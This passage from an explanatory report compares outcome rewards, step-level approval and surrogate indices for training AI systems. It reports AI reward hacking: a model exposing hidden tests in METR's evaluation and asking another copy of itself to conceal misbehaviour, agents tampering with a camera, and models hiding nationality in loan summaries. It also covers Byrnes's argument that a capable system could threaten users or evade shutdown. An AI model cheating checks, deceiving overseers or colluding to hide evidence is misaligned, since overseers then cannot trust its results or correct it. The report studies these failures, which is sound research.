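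Copying successful buyers also failed. The company trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs of leading models on the training stores. It became much better at predicting such actions, but 17 of the 24 runs in which it took over on Day 60 ended early because of errors such as malformed commands. None of the 24 earned more than the run it had taken over from. The records left out the reasoning behind the actions, which may explain the failure.

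The company adopted a method that rewards the full quarter's profit but starts the policy late in the quarter. The simulator takes an archived run by a leading model, replays it exactly up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and lets the policy finish the quarter four times. All four attempts share the archived run's history and its random events, such as customer demand, so differences in profit come from the 5 to 30 mornings that the policy controls.

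Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it finishes properly with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by that mean, so a single winner among four gets +3 and each of the others gets −1. This reward ignores how large the win was, but it limits the effect of crashes. When the company used dollar profits as the reward, a crashed attempt counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four attempts crashed and the other three did about $45,000 better than that, each of the three received an advantage of about $15,000, even if it had earned far less than the archived run. From the same starting points, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, against 94% with the 0-or-1 reward. The two versions also calculated advantages differently, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

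Half of the 16 groups in the one-bit training carried a signal. The policy won about a third of its attempts, and at that rate the formula above predicts a signal in about 78% of groups if every starting point is equally hard. The policy lost all four attempts in seven groups, mostly because the archived run was strong, and won all four in one group.

Bansal and colleagues tested the policy after only four updates, on a business not used in its development. Over 12 quarters it lost an average of $4,495, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model with the same instructions. The improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so a 95% interval runs from about −$700 to +$3,700. The trained policy withdrew its protection for customers 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8 for the untrained model, but it still spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases. GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 a quarter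 on them and made a profit.

The appendix gives more reasons for caution. On the business used for development, the trained policy earned $1,203 more than the untrained one, but the standard error was $2,562. That lead depends on counting one failed run by the untrained model as a $25,000 loss, and the company's own selection rule chose the untrained model. Instructions had a much larger effect. Safety limits and two buying rules that the researchers had worked out from past records turned the untrained model's average loss of $15,188 into a profit of $1,216, partly by preventing failed runs.

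A larger test could settle whether the $1,489 gain is real. If the estimate stayed the same, it would reach twice its standard error after about 28 quarters under each policy. A simulator can easily run that many quarters, but a real wholesaler would need seven years of trading under each policy.

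## How outcome labels fail, and the case for judging steps instead

A developer who waits for the result can still train on a misleading label. The electronics company counts a reply as a success if the customer reports no further trouble for 30 days. A factory reset may fix the fault but erase the customer's saved settings, which this label doesn't measure. The assistant may learn to tell customers that a second repair is expensive, so that fewer of them report a recurring fault. A good reply can be labeled a failure because somebody later spills coffee on the printer. A reply that blames the wrong part may still recommend a restart that happens to help, and training then reinforces the wrong diagnosis along with the fix.

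Software provides the best-documented examples, because a program's tests can run in seconds and developers often treat a pass as the outcome.

### Tests that check too much or too little

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that measures how well models repair real software. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen.

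OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct program did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came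 from a change that had fixed three faults.

The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4% of the difficult problems it covered and 16.4% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a more skilful model had little room to stand out.

OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that recommendation too later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Model-based investigators then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so their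 counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the model-based review. It is probably the worst fault for training, since wrongly approved answers did far more damage than wrongly rejected ones in the sums experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

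Broken tasks can produce passes as well as failures. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all its tasks are both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may be correct fixes that happened to meet the tests' requirements.

### When the system changes the record

A program can also pass its tests because the model has interfered with them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the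 expected answer.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Score for an attempt with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
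| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes treats the altered record as the real result. For a developer who wants to know what the model can reliably do for a customer, counting them as failures is the most sensible rule, but it depends on catching the cheating.

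Training has the same weakness, with worse consequences. Even if a developer scores detected cheating as a failure, undetected cheating still earns the full reward, so training can favour the ways of cheating that are hardest to detect.

Rewarding cheating may affect a model's behaviour beyond the task. Researchers at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training became more likely to deceive people and attempt sabotage elsewhere. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, so the effect depends on both the reward and how the training presents the cheating. In 2026, OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents are consistent with the Anthropic result but don't show that rewarded cheating was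 the cause.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed such incidents and shared them, since worse tendencies would probably have become known too. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer of them, because that model might only have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

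### When luck decides the case

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a reply is. Suppose one reply fixes the printer for 70% of customers and another for 60%. If the company sends each reply to one customer and only one of the two repairs lasts, there is a 39% chance that the worse reply was the one that worked. The company would need to send each reply to about 180 customers for the expected gap in success rates to reach twice its standard error.

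Selecting replies based on only a few results is even riskier. Suppose the company has 100 replies that work 60% of the time and ten that work 70% of the time. If it tries each on five customers and keeps those that work every time, about 82% of the replies it keeps will come from the weaker group, because that group is larger.

Luck is a random error, so it averages out over enough cases, but there are often too few outcomes for that, as with the quarterly profits in SMB Bench. Software has less of this problem because a developer can run the same task many times. Software results can still depend on luck, though. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, even if the fix was good.

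### Right answers from bad methods

Sometimes the result is correct but the method would not work on new problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, from memory, that a later version of the software had introduced the setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some of the problems, which means they had seen the material in training.

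Models can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A developer who used such tests as a reward would reinforce memory and copying as strongly as skill, even though memory and copying wouldn't help a model fix a new bug.

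A person who reads how the model reached its answer can often catch this. Outcome supervision labels only the final result, whereas process supervision labels each step leading to it. For example, a technician at the support company could mark whether each stage of the assistant's diagnosis follows from what the customer reported, without waiting 30 days.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome and process supervision on school arithmetic problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, they repeatedly trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right number. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people.

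They also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome reward model learned from whether each attempt reached the right number. The step reward model learned from people who marked the first serious mistake in a solution, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The last column of the table shows what share of the solutions with the right final answer had at least one wrong step.

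| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two forms of training produced nearly the same number of right answers. But out of 1,000 problems, the model in the first row would give about 150 right answers with faulty reasoning, and the model in the second row about 90. A test of answers alone would have missed most of this difference. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. For the model in the third row, the figure is 2.1% if both raters must see a mistake and 22.8% if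 one is enough.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy on those scores, with only five human solutions, all in the prompt, wrong steps fell to 5.5%. Cheap outcome labels can therefore teach a reward model something about good steps, at least in arithmetic, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their data.

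Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their reward models chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. The model trained on about 800,000 step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

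### Approving a step before its result is known

On ordinary mathematics problems, step labels mainly affect the quality of the reasoning, but some researchers also want them for safety. Ought (2022), a research organisation, gives two reasons to supervise process. The first is that outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect for some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades. The second is that it will eventually be easier for a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes to corrupt the measurement than to achieve the result. Ought proposes dividing a long task into short ones that people can understand and judge separately. Astronomers trusted the plan for the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and how they fitted together, although nobody had launched a telescope like it before.

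Ought concedes that outcome training has a built-in advantage. A developer who starts with well-understood parts can almost always raise the overall score by adjusting them all together, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Vision and language systems changed in this way, and the older structured designs could not compete. People also have limited time for supervision, which might be better spent specifying the outcome more carefully.

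Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the ordinary version, training judges each action by its own reward and all later ones,

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a discount of at most 1. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval,

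rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer as they occur.

In the first experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A model judge rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored how much they covered, and the program earned a reward for passing. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then a program that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA on the same rewards earned less in training but did better on the separate tests, because writing easy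 tests no longer brought a later benefit. The researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the experiment less natural.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model's rewrites never named a nationality, but they described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

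There is only weak evidence that monitoring taught the model to hide nationality. The monitor penalised any mention of it in these summaries, but in one run the researchers accidentally made the monitor reward such mentions, and the model still used the hidden code. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment shows why a short horizon works. A simulated agent must push one block into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects the block falling in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each move. Suppose the honest solution takes 10 moves, and covering the camera to push in both blocks takes 25. The honest solution then earns 0.90 and tampering earns 1.75, so ordinary training favours tampering. But covering the camera brings no immediate reward and the overseer does not approve of it, so MONA doesn't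 reinforce it. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, tampering became more likely. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with very inaccurate estimates, some horizons gave good results without tampering.

The protection depends on approving each step without using its outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers approved each summary according to the decision a fixed model made after reading it. The policy again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to methods such as *RLHS*, which shows raters simulated consequences. They accept that hindsight may reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but argue that it can reward plans that take several steps.

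MONA does not address cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a policy can still learn to make a bad step look good to the overseer. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce the move that surprised experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring for them.

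### The dispute over rewards from the world

Others see limiting a system to what people can appreciate as the main fault of current training. Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that performance is capped when people judge actions before the consequences are known. If raters think clarifying questions waste customers' time, a support assistant trained on their ratings will never discover that such questions lead to lasting repairs, but a reward based on the 30-day result could teach it that.

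Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded because they come from the environment. Examples include exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide levels. A person's report can also be grounded if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert's opinion based only on reading the recipe is not grounded.

Silver and Sutton recognise that one fixed measure would be a poor guide to what a user wants. In their sketch, a neural network chooses and combines measures to suit the user's goal, and the user's later feedback adjusts the combination. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the system started to pursue the measure at people's expense, signs of their distress would change the reward before the harm became serious. Silver and Sutton say that this process cannot guarantee a perfect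 match with what people want, and compare it to the way people revise the goals they set for each other.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future systems will learn mainly from experience but expects this plan to fail. A system rewarded for the user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the system a reason to control that feedback, such as by threatening the user. Changing the mix of measures doesn't help if a capable system could exploit every mix.

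The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's systems by watching what they do and retraining them, and he expects this to work for some time. He thinks it will stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until people can no longer switch it off. METR caught a great deal of cheating in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which supports his view of today's systems. The evaluation doesn't show what a more capable system would do, and nobody has yet been able to test his argument about such systems directly.

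Byrnes is not satisfied with MONA either. He considers it too limiting because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable systems will probably need long-term goals. In his view, the ability to carry out plans that people do not understand makes these systems both useful and dangerous.

As a test, he proposes that Silver and Sutton write down the reward function, at least as pseudocode, and let critics look for ways to exploit it. This could expose a bad proposal quickly, although a reward that survived the critics might still fail against a more inventive system. Silver and Sutton propose no test of their own, but experiments could check two predictions that follow from their argument. Systems trained on measured consequences should find good strategies that human raters undervalue, and user feedback should correct a faulty reward before it does serious damage.

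Ought expects researchers to change their minds if process-based systems produce impressive results, which would mean matching systems trained end to end on the same task. Farquhar and colleagues leave a comparison of different kinds of approval in a realistic setting to later work, but their programming experiment suggests how to run one. Researchers would train one policy on outcomes and another on approved steps, then judge both by a trustworthy result that neither training method had used. If the outcome-trained policy did much better on this withheld result, the gap would show how much the overseer's limits had reduced performance. A lead that appeared only on the training label would show that the policy had learned to exploit that label.

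## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

A developer who can't wait for the result can try to predict it from what happens soon after the output. The electronics company might notice that customers who print something the next day and don't write back within three days rarely report the fault again. It could then score a reply after three days instead of 30. An early measurement used in this way is called a surrogate. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, because deaths and relapses can take years to observe and a blood test takes a day.

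A well-known failure of an early signal comes from heart medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their heart often beats irregularly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), such drugs suppressed irregular beats, but patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo. Irregular beats had predicted death partly because they were a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque, although two late-stage trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

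In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let A be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. The criterion requires that

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S),

so that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. Among heart patients with equally few irregular beats, those on the drug would have to be exactly as likely to die as those on the placebo.

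A strong correlation with the outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surrogate to meet the criterion. Irregular heartbeats tracked the outcome closely among untreated people but failed as a surrogate. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, the surrogate and the patients' initial characteristics together explain less than 3% of the variation in the outcome. But the criterion holds once the analysis adjusts for those characteristics, because the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

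### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures a treatment's whole effect. In a paper first circulated in 2019, Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early signals into one prediction, which they called the surrogate index. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* and extend it from measuring effects to choosing actions. Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether notifications help it keep subscribers for a year, but its only early signal is whether a subscriber returns in the first week.

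1. In old records that contain the early signals S, the late outcome Y and the subscribers' characteristics X, the analyst fits a model of the average outcome, f(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]. Suppose 70% of subscribers who returned in the first week were still subscribed a year later, compared with 30% of the others.
2. In the new experiment nobody knows Y yet, so the analyst gives each subscriber a prediction, 0.7 for those who returned and 0.3 for those who did not.
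3. The analyst compares the average predictions. If notifications raise first-week returns from 50% to 60%, the average prediction rises from 50% to 54%, so the estimated effect is +4 percentage points.

The old records do not need to include the treatment, so the service can estimate the yearly effect of something it introduced last week. The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold.

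Random treatment means that, among people with the same characteristics, who gets the notifications is unrelated to how they would have behaved. Everyone must also have had some chance of getting either version. Assigning people by coin flip guarantees both conditions. The assumption fails if subscribers choose whether to turn notifications on, because keen subscribers would do so more often and also stay longer.

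Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to people with the same characteristics. The usual way to satisfy it is full mediation, where the treatment affects the outcome only through the early signals. Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the outcome directly, and it can fail even without a direct effect if a hidden cause influences both the signals and the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of free time, which makes streaming subscribers both watch more and stay longer. Some subscribers return in the first week only because of a notification. They probably have less free time than those who would have returned anyway, so they are less likely to stay. The index still counts each extra return as worth the full 40-point gap between subscribers who returned and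 those who didn't in the old records, so it overstates the benefit.

Comparability requires the relation between signals and outcome to be the same in the old records and the new experiment. Changes in the market or in measurement, such as a new definition of what counts as reading an article, can change this relation. The treatment can change it too. Yang and colleagues imagine a newspaper where only devoted subscribers read certain sections. If an offer attracts casual readers to those sections, reading them is no longer a sign of devotion.

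### A prediction with the wrong sign

Suppose notifications also annoy subscribers, which lowers their chance of staying by 6 percentage points whether or not they returned in the first week. The index does not capture this effect because annoyed subscribers do not leave until later.

| | Without notifications | With notifications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned in the first week | 50% | 60% | +10 |
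| Predicted to stay a year | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| Stayed a year | 50% | 48% | −2 |

This is a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. A larger experiment would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that the old records lack the treatment and the new experiment lacks the late outcome, so no analysis of the two datasets can reveal a direct effect.

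The paradox can also occur without a direct effect. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that raises viewing among subscribers who would stay anyway and slightly lowers it among those likely to leave. Suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal and watch two more hours a week, with no effect on whether they stay. The other 20% watch half an hour less, and their retention falls by 5 percentage points. Average viewing rises by 1.5 hours a week, while overall retention falls by 1 percentage point.

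The index's confidence interval doesn't show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, and it may be narrowest when the early signals are poor. If the signals explain 20% of the variance in the outcome, the standard deviation of the predictions is only 45% of the outcome's (the square root of 0.2). The interval around the difference between the groups is then about 45% as wide as one based on the real outcome, ignoring errors in fitting the index. If the signals explain only 5%, it is about 22% as wide. This precision is real if both assumptions hold, but otherwise the interval leaves out the main source of error.

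A developer who only has to choose between two actions can accept some error in the predicted difference between them. Yang and colleagues prove that the index selects the best action for each kind of person if it gets the sign of every difference between actions right. A predicted gain of 4 points leads to the right choice if the true gain is 1 point, but to the wrong choice if the true effect is −2.

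### Tests against the real outcome

Yang and colleagues tested their method at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to offer discounts to digital subscribers when doing so would raise long-term revenue. In the first experiment, 806 of about 45,000 subscribers got a lower price for eight weeks ($4.99 a week instead of $6.93). They were chosen at random, but subscribers who seemed likely to cancel had a higher chance of being chosen. The early signals were each subscriber's payments and reading over six months. The researchers combined these signals into an index and used it to learn a policy for choosing who gets a discount. After 18 months, they compared this policy with one learned from actual 18-month revenue.

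The policy based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts. Neither did a policy whose index used only the first month, before subscribers had reacted to the end of the discount.

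These results favour the index over a simple proxy but do not show that it is as good as the real outcome. A loss of $24 would be large compared with the $40 per subscriber that the researchers expected a similar policy to gain over three years. The newspaper's projected gain of $4 million to $5 million from both experiments was also estimated with the index, because three-year revenue was not yet available.

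Netflix has tested a simpler index on many more experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. Their index used the first 14 days of a measure of user behaviour to predict its average over 63 days. They report that the index and the 63-day data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with such a benefit, and none that the later data showed to be significantly harmful.

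The 95% figure makes the index look better than it was. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched the later data 79% of the time. The 95% figure also conflicts with another in the same paper. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the 63-day data did, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time. The task was also fairly easy, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

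The 65% figure is more useful for deciding how long to run a test. If every launch is worth the same, a company that misses 35% of good changes needs about 54% more tests to find the same number. It could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that shorter tests are probably better. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas to test and that extra tests cost little.

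*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the electronics company, that would be whether the printer still works after three days.

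The known reversals between short-term and long-term effects mostly involve changes to content quality, pricing or aggressive attempts to raise revenue. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, users at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Facebook would have rejected the change based on a two-week test. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

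Sigerson and colleagues admit that there is little systematic evidence on how often reversals happen. Platforms usually stop a test that looks very bad or very good, so their long experiments mostly test changes with moderate effects. The reversals are also a poor precedent for a chatbot trained on approval, because they often concern quality, which is what the chatbot's developer wants to improve.

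### Hidden causes and noisy signals

A company with many past experiments can use them to reduce the problem of hidden causes. Bibaut and colleagues treat each experiment as a source of random variation in the early signals. Suppose past experiments that raised first-week returns by 10 percentage points typically raised yearly retention by 2 points. Each additional point of first-week returns then corresponds to a 0.2-point increase in retention. Comparing subscribers who returned with those who did not would suggest 0.4 points. Differences in free time can't explain the lower estimate, because random assignment balances free time across groups on average.

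Small experiments create another bias. If one group happens to contain more active users, its early and late results will both look good even when the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments, this produces a correlation between early and late effects that the treatments didn't cause. One solution is to randomly split each experiment's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that their errors are unrelated. The company still needs at least as many suitable long experiments as the index has signals, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few.

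Hung and Chen's method doesn't need past experiments, but it does need two indirect measures of the hidden cause. If analysts use employment soon after a job training programme to predict earnings years later, the hidden cause might be ability or motivation. One measure could be a test score from before the programme, and the other a survey of participants' confidence after it. Because ability and motivation influence both measures, the method can separate their effect from that of early employment. The survey answers must not affect later earnings once we know a person's early employment and the hidden cause, and the test score must be unrelated to the training and to early employment except through that cause. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. It still assumes that the treatment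 has no direct effect, so it would not have detected the annoyed subscribers.

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, study signals that are noisy measures of something unobserved, such as a customer's satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction carries the treatment's whole effect, and k signals each equal satisfaction plus independent noise with v times its variance. The index then recovers on average the fraction

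k / (k + v)

of the true effect. If v is 2, one signal recovers 33% of the effect, ten recover 83% and 50 recover 96%. An error common to all the signals would remain however many the analyst added.

Lal and colleagues advise using all the signals in a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, instead of keeping only the few that best predict the outcome. In their simulations with several hidden factors, keeping the ten strongest signals did worst of the methods they tried, because some had seemed strong only by chance. They also tested ridge regression on a job assistance experiment in California that followed people for nine years. The ridge estimate of the effect on employment in the final year improved when they used more quarters of data and included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. Ordinary regression did not improve with the extra measures.

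If the early signals reflect a single hidden factor, noise shrinks the estimated effect but doesn't change its sign. With several hidden factors, the paper's formula shows that the effects through each can shrink by different amounts, which can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose a new support assistant raises retention by 3 points by increasing satisfaction but lowers it by 4 points by reducing trust. If the signals recover 90% of the first effect and 40% of the second, the index gives an estimate of 2.7 − 1.6 = +1.1 points, although the true effect is −1. Better measures of trust would reduce this error, but adding ten more measures of satisfaction would increase it.

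If the late outcome is known for some people in the experiment, the analyst does not have to assume surrogacy. Liu and colleagues start with an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and switch to one based on surrogates only if they estimate that its total error, including bias, is lower. This method still requires some outcome labels from the treatment under test.

### From an index to a training reward

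An index that has predicted the results of several long experiments can serve as a reward. Three days after each reply, the electronics company would use the customer's early behaviour and the type of fault to estimate the probability that the repair will last 30 days. It would subtract the average probability for similar faults and train on the difference, so that the policy gets no extra reward for easy cases. When the actual result arrives, it can replace the prediction.

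This reward arrives sooner than the outcome. It can also be less noisy, because an accident on day 20, such as spilt coffee, does not affect a prediction made on day three. The index rewards a reply for the usual consequences of the early behaviour it led to. This helps only if that behaviour has the same consequences when the new policy's replies lead to it.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify recommendation system that updates its predictions every day. The paper treats recommending new podcasts as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and receives the result only for the option it picked. The reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. If a listener has played it on six of the first ten days, those six already count towards the total, and the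 system only has to predict the count for the remaining 50.

The system starts with a statistical model, fitted to older podcasts, of how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. It uses each new day of data to update its estimate of a podcast's average reward and the uncertainty around that estimate. To make a recommendation, it draws a plausible value for each podcast from these estimates and recommends the podcast with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, keeps trying podcasts with uncertain rewards until there is good evidence against them.

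The researchers compared several versions of the system in simulations using real listening records for 200 podcasts. They measured regret, the reward lost by not always recommending the best podcast. A version that used only whether the listener returned on the second day made poor recommendations throughout. One that waited for complete 60-day results did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The version that used each day's data as it arrived did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that received all 60 days of data immediately.

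Most of this advantage came from the older podcasts. When the researchers replaced the fitted model with an uninformative one, the daily updates did about as well as waiting for complete results. In another simulation, with 60 podcasts available at a time and one replaced each day, the fitted version had less than half the regret of either alternative. Waiting for complete results did not help there even after day 60, because each podcast left the selection at about the time its first complete results arrived. Spotify now uses the approach in its live system, and the researchers, several of whom worked there, report that it performed best in a large live comparison.

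### Why optimising an index can break it

The podcast system chooses among programmes that other people made, so it can change what a second-day return indicates about a listener only by recommending a podcast to different people. A language model writes its own outputs, so it has far more ways to change an early signal without changing the outcome that the signal used to predict.

Sigerson and colleagues call this danger "metric gaming". A platform may find in past experiments that engagement on day seven predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends notifications every seven days, engagement on day seven will rise, but it will no longer predict later engagement as it did in the old data. The electronics company's assistant could game its index in a similar way by telling customers to wait ten days before reporting further trouble. In the old records, three days of silence usually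 meant a working printer, so this advice would score well on the index even if the repair had failed.

As with any proxy, training can also push the early signals beyond the range of the old records. In the notification example, a policy that raised first-week returns by 30 points would have a predicted retention gain of 12 points, even if it annoyed many subscribers. Validation only partly protects against this, because an index that predicted the results of earlier experiments may fail on a different kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying an index learned from notification experiments to changes in ranking, and training may move a policy just as far from its starting point.

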